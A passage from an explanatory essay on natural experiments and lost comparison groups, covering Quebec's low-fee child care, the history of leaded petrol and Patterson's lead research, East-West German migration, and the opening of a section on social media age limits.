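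Surveying more children also cannot solve the statistical problem that only one province adopted the programme. If the programme had had no effect and each province's results had drifted at random, Quebec would still have shown the worst change of the ten provinces one time in ten. To avoid false confidence, Baker, Gruber and Milligan reduced their early data to 20 figures, one before and one after the programme for each province, and set a stricter threshold for significance. In the 2019 article they also adjusted for having tested many outcomes. Neither step can separate the programme's effects from those of another event that affected only Quebec.

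Haeck, Lebihan and Merrigan (2018) challenge the long-run results most directly, in *Universal Child Care and Long-Term Effects on Child Well-Being*. They confirmed most of the harm to preschool children and found it in later cohorts too, so it was not limited to the programme's first years. But only a smaller effect on anxiety remained among children at school, and they found no lasting effects among those aged 12 to 19. They studied health, behaviour and development, so their results don't directly contradict the crime figures.

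Milligan had written in 2015 that the harm might be transitional or might disappear at older ages. He also pointed out that three research teams had reached similar conclusions about young children. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but all three teams studied the same reform in the same province, so anything else that harmed children in Quebec could have misled all of them. I find the evidence of worse behaviour in early childhood fairly convincing. The evidence of harm in the teenage years is weaker. The effect that researchers most often find at school age is anxiety, the one that also rose among children too old for the programme.

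### From one province to the whole country

The other provinces remained a comparison group because of political disagreement, not because they were waiting to learn from Quebec. Extending low-fee care across the country was a major point of contention in the 2006 federal election and an issue again in 2015, when one proposal was for care at $15 a day. Political disagreement also preserved a comparison group for the 2014 Medicaid expansion.

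Other provinces held out until the federal government offered to pay. In its April 2021 budget, Justin Trudeau's government set a goal of reducing fees to an average of $10 a day within five years, and cited the high employment of mothers in Quebec as evidence that this would work. Every province and territory had signed an agreement by the end of March 2022.

The policy spread even though policymakers could easily have known about the reported harm. The first results had been public since 2005, and the crime results appeared midway through the 2015 election campaign. Milligan advised Trudeau on economic policy that year, although he said they had not discussed child care.

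This was not necessarily a mistake. The gain in mothers' employment was large and well established, while economists still disagreed about the effects on teenagers. A government that believed the worst estimates could also have chosen to improve the care rather than withhold it, and Milligan hoped the debate would turn to children's early environments. The benefits were also easier to see than the harm. A mother knows that she has a job and pays a low fee, but she cannot know how anxious her child would have been without the programme. In 2005, Baker, Gruber and Milligan thought families might use the programme less if they learned from experience that they were no better off. By 2018, Quebec was spending more than $2 billion a year on it.

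Improving care requires staff, and they are scarce in 2026. CSLS, a Canadian economic research centre, calls the workforce a key bottleneck in *The Economic Returns of Accessible and Affordable Child Care in Canada* (2026). Wages for early childhood educators have risen faster than average since 2021, but pay remains low, many jobs are unfilled, and employment is barely higher than before the pandemic. If mediocre care caused the trouble in Quebec, expanding with too few staff risks repeating it. CSLS also cites mothers' employment and earnings in Quebec as evidence of large economic returns.

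### The comparisons that remain

Researchers can still use the comparison with Quebec after the national expansion, because children who missed low-fee care remain untreated as adults. Children in other provinces who were born by 2016 had reached school age, or nearly reached it, when the national programme began. Researchers can compare them with people born in Quebec between 2000 and 2016, who were eligible for all five years. The oldest of the Quebec group will turn 30 in 2030 and the youngest in 2046, so there is time to find out whether Quebec's programme affected their adult health and earnings. People who move between provinces will blur the comparison unless the records show where they lived as small children.

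Every province now has low-fee care, so children born today cannot be compared with children in a province without it. Quebec cannot serve as the comparison group for the other provinces, because it has had the programme for almost thirty years. American states are another possibility, but they differ from Canadian provinces in health care and parental leave as well as child care.

The shortage of places leaves some differences to study within Canada. Researchers could compare areas where places grew quickly with areas where they did not, as they compared states with many and few people eligible for Medicaid. But places may grow fastest where parents are richer or local governments better organised. Comparing children who get a place with those on a waiting list has a similar weakness, since parents who apply early may differ from those who apply late. If oversubscribed centres drew names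 by lot, this difference would disappear, and researchers could measure the effect of a place in low-fee care by comparing the children who got one with those who missed out. The children who missed out would not be a fully untreated group, because many would go to other centres or get a place a year later.

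## Leaded petrol: when no unexposed people were left

Canada's other provinces could go without low-fee child care for as long as their governments wished, but a community could not avoid lead from petrol so easily, because other people's cars put it into the community's air and food. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that practically every American born between 1966 and 1975 had more lead in their blood as a small child than doctors now accept. Researchers studying lead's effects on children had no unexposed children for comparison.

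### A quick success and an early warning

In 1921 General Motors was far behind Ford in sales, and its Cadillac suffered from engine knock, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The company's laboratory found that adding tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knock. Leaded petrol went on sale in early 1923, and the top three finishers in that year's Indianapolis 500 used it. The makers called it Ethyl and left the word "lead" off the label, according to Needleman (1998) in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*.

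Some of the harm was immediate. At least 13 workers in factories making the additive died, and more than 300 became psychotic. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference. Several public health experts warned that exhaust fumes could harm the general population, but they had little evidence, and most of the data came from the industry. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the makers, promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. A New York hospital doctor proposed the opposite, that sales should wait until someone had shown conclusively that the petrol was not poisonous.

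Kehoe's rule prevailed. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that it suited the makers even if leaded petrol was harmful, because proving the harm would take a long time. Widespread use would also remove the unexposed people researchers needed to prove it.

A committee of experts reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol. But it warned that longer use might cause lead poisoning in susceptible people, or chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more studies and left them to the industry. Sales resumed that June. By the early 1950s the additive used over 100,000 tons of lead a year, and by the early 1970s more than 270,000 tons in the United States and 350,000 worldwide.

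More than fifty years passed between the first sale of leaded petrol and the first convincing evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children's minds. Little of that delay came from waiting for children to grow up, as researchers had to in the Quebec case, because lead can lower a child's test scores by the age of five or ten. The harm was present for most of those fifty years, but researchers either weren't looking for it or were using the wrong comparison group.

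### Kehoe's comparison groups

Kehoe looked for unexposed people. At the General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, he measured lead in workers who handled the additive and compared them with workers in the same plant who did not. The second group had lead in their blood too, and he concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that anyone in that plant would have absorbed some, he went to a rural village outside Mexico City. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, which he took as confirmation. But they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe had measured and dismissed.

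A comparison group that has also been exposed to lead misleads researchers in two ways. Suppose people naturally have 1 unit of lead in their bodies, handling the additive raises this to 80, and working elsewhere in the plant raises it to 40. A researcher who compares the two groups of workers will conclude that handling the additive doubles a person's lead, when it actually raises it eightyfold. He will also conclude that 40 is the natural level, and therefore probably safe.

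Kehoe might have made this mistake even if he had studied a completely unexposed village, because his chemicals, instruments and laboratory air all contained lead. Such contamination was common. Ng (1982) describes how researchers contaminated their samples with lead while collecting and analysing them, then mistook it for natural lead.

Comparisons over time were also flawed. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since the 1930s, despite the growth in traffic. But the early measurements included more samples from industrial sites than the later ones, which alone may have produced the apparent decline.

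Critics of the lead industry wrote both histories, and one of them, Needleman, also led some of the research that later established the harm. They may judge Kehoe's character too harshly, but the faults in his comparison groups would be just as serious if he had been entirely sincere.

### Typical lead and natural lead

While using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), kept finding more lead in his chemicals, in soil and in ice than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to measure the lead in samples without contaminating them.

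In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical, meaning that most people had them. He believed that every living American was far above the natural level, which is what people would have if nobody had mined, smelted or burned lead.

He therefore had to estimate the natural level without any unexposed people. He looked at the amounts of other metals, such as barium and calcium, in people and their surroundings, and used the metals' chemical similarities to infer how much lead there would be without industry. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his findings, gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbs each day. In natural conditions, a person would absorb about 1 microgram from food, 0.05 from water and 0.004 from air. A non-smoker in an American city absorbed 20 micrograms from food, 1 from water and 10 from air, or about 30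 times the natural total.

The same figures show why country people were no use as an unexposed comparison group. They absorbed less lead from the air than city people, 1 microgram a day instead of 10, but just as much from food and water, for a total of 22 micrograms a day against 31 in the city. A researcher who treated them as unexposed would have found that city life added 9 micrograms a day, but missed the roughly 21 that industry had added for everyone. Blood measurements are consistent with this. Patterson told the Senate subcommittee that blood contained 0.17 parts per million of lead in cities, about 50% more than the 0.11 outside them.

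These figures also suggest that a town could not have kept its residents unexposed by banning leaded petrol. Its air would have been cleaner, but its food would still have come from fields where exhaust lead had settled, and often from cans sealed with lead solder.

Patterson could trace the lead to its source because isotope proportions vary between lead ores. Lead from the air of Los Angeles, petrol in San Diego and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen had the same proportions, while lead that settled on the ocean floor near California in prehistoric times had different ones.

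Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. He called Patterson's inferences about natural lead "remarkably naive". His more substantial objection was that the human body seemed able to adapt to the lead that industry had added. Patterson thought a few thousand years was far too short for people to evolve such a tolerance. Neither man could settle the point by measuring lead levels alone, since a high level is not in itself proof of harm.

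### Ice, sediment and bones

Patterson's natural level was still an estimate. To check it, he and his co-workers measured materials that dated from before industrial pollution.

Old ice can also become contaminated. In *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, Ng and Patterson took five sections of ice core, between 1,500 and 5,500 years old, and chiselled off thin layers from the outside to the centre. In the sections from Greenland, the outermost ice contained about a million nanograms of lead per kilogram and the centre as little as 1.4. Some of the outside lead had reached the centre, so even that figure was an upper limit. Other scientists who found high levels in similar ice had repeated Kehoe's mistake of assuming that high levels were natural.

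In *Lead in Albacore*, Settle and Patterson (1980) compared the bones of modern Americans with those of Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier in an unpolluted environment. They also reported that canned tuna contained 10,000 times its natural concentration of lead. Nobody had noticed this contamination for decades because laboratories were measuring lead incorrectly.

| Comparison | Increase in lead | Source |
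|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice, over 3,000 years | About 300-fold | Ng and Patterson |
| Antarctic ice, over the past century | At least 10-fold | Ng and Patterson |
| Skeletons, ancient Peruvians to modern Americans | 500-fold | Settle and Patterson |
| Diet, prehistoric (estimated) to modern American | More than 100-fold | Settle and Patterson |

Sediments in a remote inland region showed a parallel rise in industrial lead. In 1965, Patterson had estimated that the average American body held about 100 times its natural amount of lead. That estimate had sounded wild to Kehoe, but it now looked low.

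Lead from damp soil enters buried bones and hides the amount that the person absorbed in life, as Patterson, Shirahata and Ericson explain in *Lead in ancient human bones and its relevance to historical developments*. Researchers who don't correct for this will overestimate ancient exposure and so understate the modern increase. Natural levels also varied. *Natural skeletal levels of lead in Homo sapiens sapiens* covers two groups of Native Americans who lived 700 and 1,000 years ago, and the average ratio of lead to calcium in tooth enamel was nearly four times as high in one as in the other. That difference is small next to a 500-fold increase. Mummies found at Qilakitsoq in Greenland provide independent evidence of low natural levels. Their bones contained about as little lead as the lowest levels in ancient Nubians and Peruvians, according to *Bone analysis*.

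The ratios cover all industrial lead, not just lead from petrol. Erel, Pinhasi and colleagues (2021), in *Lead in Archeological Human Bones Reflecting Historical Changes in Lead Production*, tracked human lead exposure through about 12,000 years of settlement in Italy and found that it changed with lead production long before there were cars.

Some researchers looked for living people with little exposure. Piomelli, Corash and colleagues measured one such group in *Blood lead concentrations in a remote Himalayan population* (1980). These people were probably not completely unexposed, since industrial lead had reached even Antarctica. They would also have been a poor comparison for judging harm, because a Himalayan village differs from an American suburb in schooling, diet and much else that affects a child's test scores.

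### Comparing more lead with less

Bones and ice had shown how much lead people had absorbed, but not what it did to them. To find out, researchers compared children with a lot of lead in their bodies to children with less. The study of the original Medicaid programme used the same reasoning when it compared states where many children qualified with states where few did.

In 1979 Needleman and his co-workers measured lead in dentine, the hard tissue beneath tooth enamel, from children who showed no signs of lead poisoning. Children with more lead did worse on tests of IQ and of verbal and auditory processing, and on measures of behaviour at school, as *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts. Visible symptoms typically begin at about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. An analysis in 1990 combined twelve later studies and found strong evidence of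 harm far below that level.

Families exposed to more lead may also be poorer or live in older houses, and either could lower a child's scores. Researchers can adjust for such differences but can't be sure they have caught them all. Studies in several countries found the same pattern, which makes these other explanations less likely, since poverty and lead need not go together in the same way everywhere. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, a study of over 4,000 children found that those with more lead in their blood scored lower in mathematics and reading, even among children below 5 micrograms per decilitre. There was no sign of a threshold below which lead was harmless.

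When everyone has a high dose, this method can badly underestimate the total harm. Suppose the first 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood lower a child's IQ by 4 points, the next 10 by 2 and the next 10 by 1. A child at 30 has lost 7 points. A researcher who compares her with a child at 20 sees a difference of 1 point. If he assumes that every microgram does the same harm, he will estimate her total loss at 3 points, less than half the true figure. The real relationship has this general shape, with the most harm per microgram at the lowest levels.

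American researchers in the 1970s could hardly have studied the low end of that curve. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young children in a survey from 1976 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre. It puts the pre-industrial level at 0.016, and an older estimate is about 0.1. By either estimate, the "low-lead" children of the time had at least 50 times the natural level.

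### Taking the lead out

Researchers could study children with much less lead in their blood only after governments began removing it from petrol. Shanghai started in 1997 as a pilot project. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of the city's children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% in 1997 to 25.7% in 1998. Other changes in the city may have contributed to this before-and-after difference, but few things besides petrol could have lowered children's blood lead so much in one year. Until the nationwide ban in July 2000, Chinese cities that still sold leaded petrol could have served as a comparison group for Shanghai. By 2006 the city's share was down to 5.8%.

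Governments did not agree to phase out leaded petrol worldwide until 2002, at a summit in South Africa, according to *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life*. That was almost eighty years after it was first sold.

In the United States, lead in children's blood fell as sales of leaded petrol fell. The estimates by McFarland and colleagues show the less exposed children disappearing and coming back:

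| Year of birth | Share with more than 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood |
|---|---|
| 1940–45 | 50.9% |
| 1951–55 | 89.6% |
| 1966–70 | 100% |
| 1976–80 | 99.0% |
| 1986–90 | 37.0% |
| 1996–2000 | 13.1% |
| 2011–15 | 1.4% |

For children born from 1976 onwards, these figures come mainly from a national health survey that took blood from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No representative measurements exist for earlier years, so McFarland and colleagues worked out how blood lead varied with national consumption of leaded petrol from 1976 to 1993, then used that relationship to estimate blood lead back to 1940.

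To estimate the damage, researchers sorted Americans alive in 2015 into seven groups by their blood lead as small children. For each group, they multiplied the number of people by the IQ loss that studies of children in several countries imply for that lead level, then added up the results. The total was 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per American. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

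The exposure estimates are more reliable than the estimate of IQ loss, at least from 1976 on. Petrol consumption closely predicted blood lead in the years with measurements, but lead was declining in those years. If children in the 1940s got more of their lead from paint and pipes, petrol sales would be a poor guide to their exposure and would probably understate it. The IQ estimate carries over any error in the borrowed curve, including any failure to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. It also assumes that a deficit measured in childhood lasts, which McFarland and colleagues think is largely true. Nobody has checked the total against Americans who grew up in the 1960s without lead exposure, because no such group exists.

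A loss like this would not show up in average IQ scores either, because test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. Changes in personality are just as hard to notice. If most people of the same age became slightly more anxious, they would probably see this as typical of their generation. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports a follow-up study in which McFarland and his co-authors estimated that lead had shifted neuroticism and conscientiousness across the whole population.

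### Archived blood and its limits

Researchers faced a similar shortage of unexposed people when studying PFAS, synthetic fluorinated chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics. So many people now have PFAS in their blood that researchers looking for uncontaminated blood turned to archived samples donated before the chemicals spread.

A natural baseline is in one respect easier to establish for PFAS than for lead. Lead occurs in nature, so Patterson had to find out how much of it was natural, whereas people who lived before anyone manufactured PFAS would have had essentially none. Old blood is still useful for checking laboratories. If an instrument detects PFAS in a sample older than the chemicals, the sample must have been contaminated later, as happened with lead in Kehoe's laboratory. Samples from successive decades can also show when exposure began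 and how fast it grew.

But a stored sample cannot show how an unexposed community would live today. The Peruvians of 1,800 years ago had very little lead in their bones, but they also lived without cars, modern schools or antibiotics. Even if we knew how well their children could reason, we could not tell how American children of the 1960s would have done in the same classrooms if they had not been exposed to lead. A living unexposed community would have given researchers that comparison, and shown drivers and legislators how people managed without the additive.

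The second of these mattered less for lead than it might for other technologies. Cars ran on unleaded fuel before 1923 and again while sales of leaded petrol were suspended in 1925. Replacing the additive required a different fuel and engines to suit it, but people did not have to change how they lived. If a harmful technology changed how people raise children or organise their work, engineers could not restore the earlier practices from a frozen sample.

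## Migration and the comparison of East and West Germany

People who still live by earlier practices can move away, which makes two systems harder to compare. About a fifth of East Germans went west before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and their flight still complicates research on communism.

### When people want different things

Free movement can leave communities different from one another. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, imagined people moving to the town whose services and taxes suit them best, much as they choose goods in a shop. Parents may look for good schools, while somebody else wants a municipal golf course. The more the towns differ, the closer people come to getting what they want.

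The model assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have fixed tastes and live on dividends, so that no job ties them to a place. It also assumes that there are many towns and that one town's services do not help or harm the residents of another. Difference-in-differences relies on a similar assumption of no spillovers between groups, which leaded petrol violated.

Finally, every town has an ideal size, at which it can provide its services most cheaply. Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it lose them. Tiebout gives the example of a town whose ideal population of 13,000 needs 500 yards of beach. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can't double in size, and anyone it has no room for must choose the next best town.

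### When people want the same thing

Migration has a different effect if people agree on which places are better. In *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, the anthropologist Hawks quotes a 2008 essay by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study how cultures evolve. They argue that people move to societies with a more attractive way of life, which spreads those societies' ideas and institutions. If the newcomers or their children adopt local practices, those practices gain followers even if no other society copies them.

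Suppose communities A and D from the earlier example each have 1,000 residents. A spends its money on schools and D on parks, and in each community half the people care most about schools and half about parks. Under Tiebout's assumptions, 500 people move in each direction, so both communities still have 1,000 residents.

Now suppose everybody cares most about children's health. A's new policy puts its score 2 points ahead in year 1, and every year some of D's remaining residents leave for A.

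| How people choose | D at the start | D after 5 years | D after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By differing tastes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| By health score, 10% of D leaving each year | 1,000 | 590 | 349 |
| By health score, 20% of D leaving each year | 1,000 | 328 | 107 |

The policy's harm appears in year 11. Even at the slower rate, D has lost almost two-thirds of its people by then. If its school needs at least 400 residents to stay open, the school closed in year 9. People in A may move back once they see D doing better, and the old rules will still be in force there. But they will already have been exposed to the policy for ten years, so the only untreated people are the 349 who never left.

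Free movement therefore empties a community when people rank places in the same order and judge them by results they can already see. Tiebout assumed that residents are fully informed, so they would know about the harm in year 11, but real families know only the scores so far. His limit on community size would keep D from emptying, because if A ran out of housing at 1,300 residents, the other 700 would stay in D.

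Sorting by taste preserves both communities but makes them harder to compare. After the exchange, all the people who care most about schools live in A. Children in A would probably do better on tests than children in D even if the schools were equally good.

### What newcomers do when they arrive

Communities can also grow alike if people move at random and keep their old habits. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, adapted a model from genetics to study this. If a share m of each community leaves in every generation and migrants settle at random, the share of people with a given custom changes as follows:

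new share = (1 − m) × old share + m × average share across all communities

Each generation, the difference between any two communities shrinks by m, the fraction of people who move. If one in ten people moves, a difference of 100 percentage points falls to 35 after ten generations. If one in three moves, it falls to less than 2.

Migrants don't usually keep all their old habits, though. Mesoudi cites a study of four generations of migrants in the United States that tracked 26 attitudes to matters such as family, religion and government. By the second generation, half of these had moved at least halfway towards the attitudes of the adopted country, and by the fourth, 23 had. In his model, a fairly weak tendency to copy the local majority is enough to preserve realistic differences between communities.

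That tendency does not save D, because everybody is moving in the same direction. Each newcomer who adopts A's way of life leaves one fewer person who knows D's. In mathematical models where people move towards attractive societies, less attractive practices survive somewhere if local influences are strong compared with migration. If migration is stronger, the outcome depends partly on the initial size of each society.

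Many people can't easily move to a more successful community. *Subaks* are groups of rice farmers on Bali who share irrigation water, and some subaks get better harvests than others. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* found it plausible that farmers had moved to the more productive groups, but found little evidence that they had. One reason may be that land rights made moving difficult.

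### Two regions that already differed

Many economists have treated the division of Germany as a natural experiment, an event that puts similar people into different conditions almost at random. East Germany (the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) was under communist rule from 1949 until its collapse, while West Germany had a market economy and elected governments. In a study of communism, the East is the treated community and the West is the untreated one.

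Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, argue that the two populations were not similar enough for this. The border did not simply mark where the armies stopped in 1945. American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed on it in September 1944, and it followed the old boundaries of states and provinces almost exactly. Becker and colleagues compared counties on either side, using records from before the Second World War:

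| Measure | Future West | Future East |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestants, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Births outside marriage, 1937 | 6.7% | 10.0% |

Comparing only places near the border does not remove the problem. Even among the 59 counties on the border, the blue-collar share was 7.3 percentage points higher on the eastern side.

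The occupation then widened some differences before the GDR existed. The Soviet Union dismantled factories in its zone and took reparations of 1,065 Reichsmarks per person, compared with 23 in the West. By 1948 the East's stock of industrial buildings and machinery had fallen to 69% of its 1936 level, while the West's had grown.

Difference-in-differences can account for an old gap if researchers know its size and how it would have developed. In 2009, 58.1% of births in eastern Germany were outside marriage, compared with 26.5% in the west, a gap of 31.6 points. In 1937, the gap was 3.3 points, and the eastern rate was one and a half times the western one. If the gap in points had persisted, it would explain about a tenth of the 2009 gap. If the ratio had persisted, it would explain about 13 points, or two-fifths. One year of pre-war data isn't enough to tell which assumption is better.

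Many studies don't have even that much, because they measure attitudes that nobody surveyed before the war, such as attitudes to tax evasion. East Germans disapprove of it more strongly than West Germans, but Becker and colleagues know of no pre-war data on the subject, so any earlier gap can't be measured and subtracted.

### Who left before the Wall

About 875,000 people moved from the Soviet zone to the western zones between the end of the war and 1949. Another 2.75 million left between September 1950 and December 1961, many of them through Berlin, where people could cross fairly freely from the eastern to the western sectors. The Soviet zone had about 18 million inhabitants in 1946, so roughly one in five left.

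In *Leaving Socialism Behind*, an essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, Berman (2025) reports that East Germany's population fell from 18.4 million in 1950 to 16.4 million in 1989, while West Germany's rose from 50 million to 62 million. Berman calls this an "indisputable judgment on the failure of socialism". The flight from East to West is strong evidence that people preferred the West, but these totals measure it only roughly because they also reflect births, deaths and immigration from other countries.

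The people who left differed from the East's population as a whole. Becker and colleagues used a 1971 survey of West Germans to compare early arrivals from the East with locals. They found that 60.8% of the arrivals had more than basic schooling, compared with 39.2% of the locals. The arrivals were also more likely to be white-collar workers, civil servants or self-employed. The head of the Soviet zone's statistical office said that the zone acted like a sieve, "holding back the aged, sick and single".

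Selective migration can create a gap in education between East and West by itself. Suppose that 39.2% of people in both parts of Germany initially had more than basic schooling, and that among the fifth who left the East the share was 60.8%, as it was among the arrivals in the West. The share among those who stayed in the East would fall to 33.8%, while the share in the West, including the arrivals, would rise to about 41%. The gap would be about 7 points even if communism had no effect on anyone's education. The real effect of selection may have been smaller, since some arrivals came as children and went to school in the West.

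Nearly all these migrants joined the population that researchers use for comparison, so their move changed both groups. If someone who disliked state control left Dresden for Hamburg, the average East German became more favourable to the state and the average West German less so.

About half a million people moved from West to East Germany before 1961. There are no reliable data on who they were, but some were committed communists. Between 1949 and 1961, 19 people sat on the Politburo, the committee that ruled East Germany, and six of them came from what had become West Germany.

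### What the comparison can still show

Earlier differences and selective flight can't explain the whole economic gap. Income per person was similar in the two regions before the war, but when the GDR collapsed, its output per person was less than half of West Germany's. For the loss of the fifth who left to have halved output per person by itself, they would have to have produced 60% of the East's output, six times as much per person as those who stayed. Nothing in the data on their schooling or jobs suggests a difference of that size. Estimates of East German output are uncertain because the country had no market prices, but Becker and colleagues have no doubt that people in the West were much better off.

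Attitudes are harder to compare. In 2007 Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported that former East Germans wanted more state support and income redistribution than West Germans did. They defended the comparison by arguing that pre-war incomes had been similar, that the war had damaged both regions, and that selective migration was probably too weak to explain their results. Becker and colleagues reply that some of the difference may well come from the East's older left-wing leanings and from the departure of people who disliked communism.

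Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also found that attitudes in the East moved towards those in the West after 1990. This is better evidence that political systems shape opinion, because an old and stable regional difference would not have started to shrink when the system changed. But it is not conclusive if West Germans who moved east appeared in the surveys as easterners.

An experiment with students shows how hard it is to separate selection from influence. Jeannette Brosig-Koch and her co-authors had students in Magdeburg (East) and Essen (West) play games that tested their willingness to share. East Germans shared less in both 1995 and 2009. West Germans studying in the East resembled East German students in some respects. These West Germans may have picked up local habits, or those who already had such habits may have been more likely to choose an eastern university.

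Comparing East Germans with different exposure to socialism avoids much of this difficulty, as comparing people with different eligibility did for the original Medicaid programme. Fuchs-Schündeln and Paolo Masella compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who had spent different numbers of years in socialist schools when Germany reunited. An extra year lowered the chance of getting a college degree and harmed men's prospects at work. Becker and colleagues accept that their objections do not affect this method. However, it measures the effect of one more year of socialist schooling, not of communism as a whole.

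Other researchers still compare East with West but also look for variation within the East. The economics blog post *Communism still matters liberty still matters* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) sets the criticism by Becker and colleagues beside a study by Christine Laudenbach, Ulrike Malmendier and Alexandra Niessen-Ruenzi. The study found that East Germans still invested less in shares decades after reunification, but that this effect reversed among those with bad experiences of the old system, such as heavy pollution or religious oppression. Pre-war culture and the flight of the 1950s do not, on their own, obviously explain why the difference would depend on pollution in the 1980s.

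Whether flight from East Germany biases the comparison depends on the question. A study of how communism changes a person must separate the influence of communism from the departure of people who disliked it. In a study of what communism did to East Germany as a place, the loss of so many educated people is part of the effect.

### When leaving weakens protest, and when it helps

Selection also affects whether a community can correct its mistakes. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or state. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change things. Exit can weaken voice by removing the people most likely to complain.

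Hirschman had seen this himself as a young Jew in Germany in the 1930s. Heins (2020) quotes his later recollection that most of the young emigrated, as he did, and left behind a "severely weakened" community. But Hirschman added that effective protest was no longer possible whether people left or stayed, so his case does not show that emigration prevented protest.

*Migration in Search of Good Government* presents a model in which some residents judge policies better than others, and these residents are the most willing to move to a well-run city. Their arrival makes the city more likely to choose good policies in future, while the places they left may fail. When a harm is delayed, however, even good judges have only early results to go on, so they may gather in the community where the harm is about to appear. They could help it recover later, but their old community would have lost them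 during the years when it most needed people to defend its own policies.

In East Germany, emigration removed much of the early opposition. Ministers from the Christian Democratic Union, a centre-right party, served in the Soviet zone's first governments. All of them resigned, some because they were forced to, and went west. The Wall then closed this route for most people, who still had no safe way to protest.

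In 1989 exit and voice strengthened each other. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, wrote that until then people had mostly experienced the two as alternatives. That year, large numbers of East Germans fled to the West while growing crowds demonstrated in the main cities. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and others that they were staying. Activists later told Hirschman that one meaning of staying was "you won't get rid of us".

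Pfaff argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) that the mass departures gave protesters something to rally around. They marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. According to the political scientist Lohmann, turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Wall fell. The GDR ceased to exist on 3 October 1990, when its five states joined West Germany.

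East Germans could replace their system quickly because West Germany already had a working alternative. Life expectancy in the East soon caught up with the West. Economic output per person rose sharply at first but then stopped catching up, despite large transfers of money, so even adopting a working system did not undo all the damage.

Reunification also ended the comparison between two functioning systems. Researchers can still study people who grew up in the GDR, but if an East German institution would have taken fifty years to produce some benefit, they can no longer observe it.

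Germany is an example of how migration can damage a comparison. But East Germans moved to a system whose advantages were already visible and proved lasting, so their migration did not spread a hidden harm.

### Free exit and the survival of a comparison group

Closing the border in 1961 preserved the comparison by forcibly keeping people in the East. Between September 1950 and December 1961, an average of about 1.35% of the East's population left each year. At that rate, almost a third of the remaining population would have left by 1989, not counting births and new arrivals. East Germany might have survived as a smaller country, but the people who stayed would have been even less like those in the West.

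The value of the evidence could not justify confining some 17 million people, and confinement did not produce a clean comparison. A fifth of the population had already left before the Wall was built. Confinement also changed the lives of those who remained, especially near the border with West Germany, where the authorities forcibly moved whole villages and made frequent checks. Alexandra Avdeenko found that voters there later gave less support to the successor of the ruling communist party than voters elsewhere in the East, although the border area had, if anything, been more communist before the war. A study of East Germans after 1961 therefore measures the combined effect of communism and confinement.

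Researchers can reduce selection bias by grouping people according to where they lived at the start, including those who later moved away. Suppose a policy lowers a health score by 10 points for the 80% of people who stay and has no effect on the 20% who leave before it can harm them. The average loss among all original residents is 8 points, and dividing that by the share who stayed, 0.8, gives the 10-point effect on those who stayed.

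This requires records that follow people across borders, and it works badly if nearly everyone leaves. If only 5% stayed, the average loss would be half a point, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Better records also cannot keep a shrinking community going as a working alternative.

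## Social media and the age limits copied from Australia

Joining a social network takes a few minutes, whereas moving from East to West Germany meant giving up a home and often a job. Once most people of the same age have joined, those who stay off miss much of what their friends are doing, so an unexposed group can disappear quickly. This happened at American colleges within two years of Facebook's launch in 2004.

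Since December 2025, governments have been copying Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. If teenagers obey it, Australia will have the less exposed comparison group that researchers lost in the 2000s. But if enough countries adopt similar limits, few countries without one will remain for researchers to use in judging whether the limits do good or harm.

### Facebook opens at one college after another

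Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and did not open to the general public until September 2006. In between, it let in one college after another and required users to have an email address from their college. It expanded gradually because it had too few servers to admit everyone at once, and because it wanted to seem exclusive and attract users who already knew one another.

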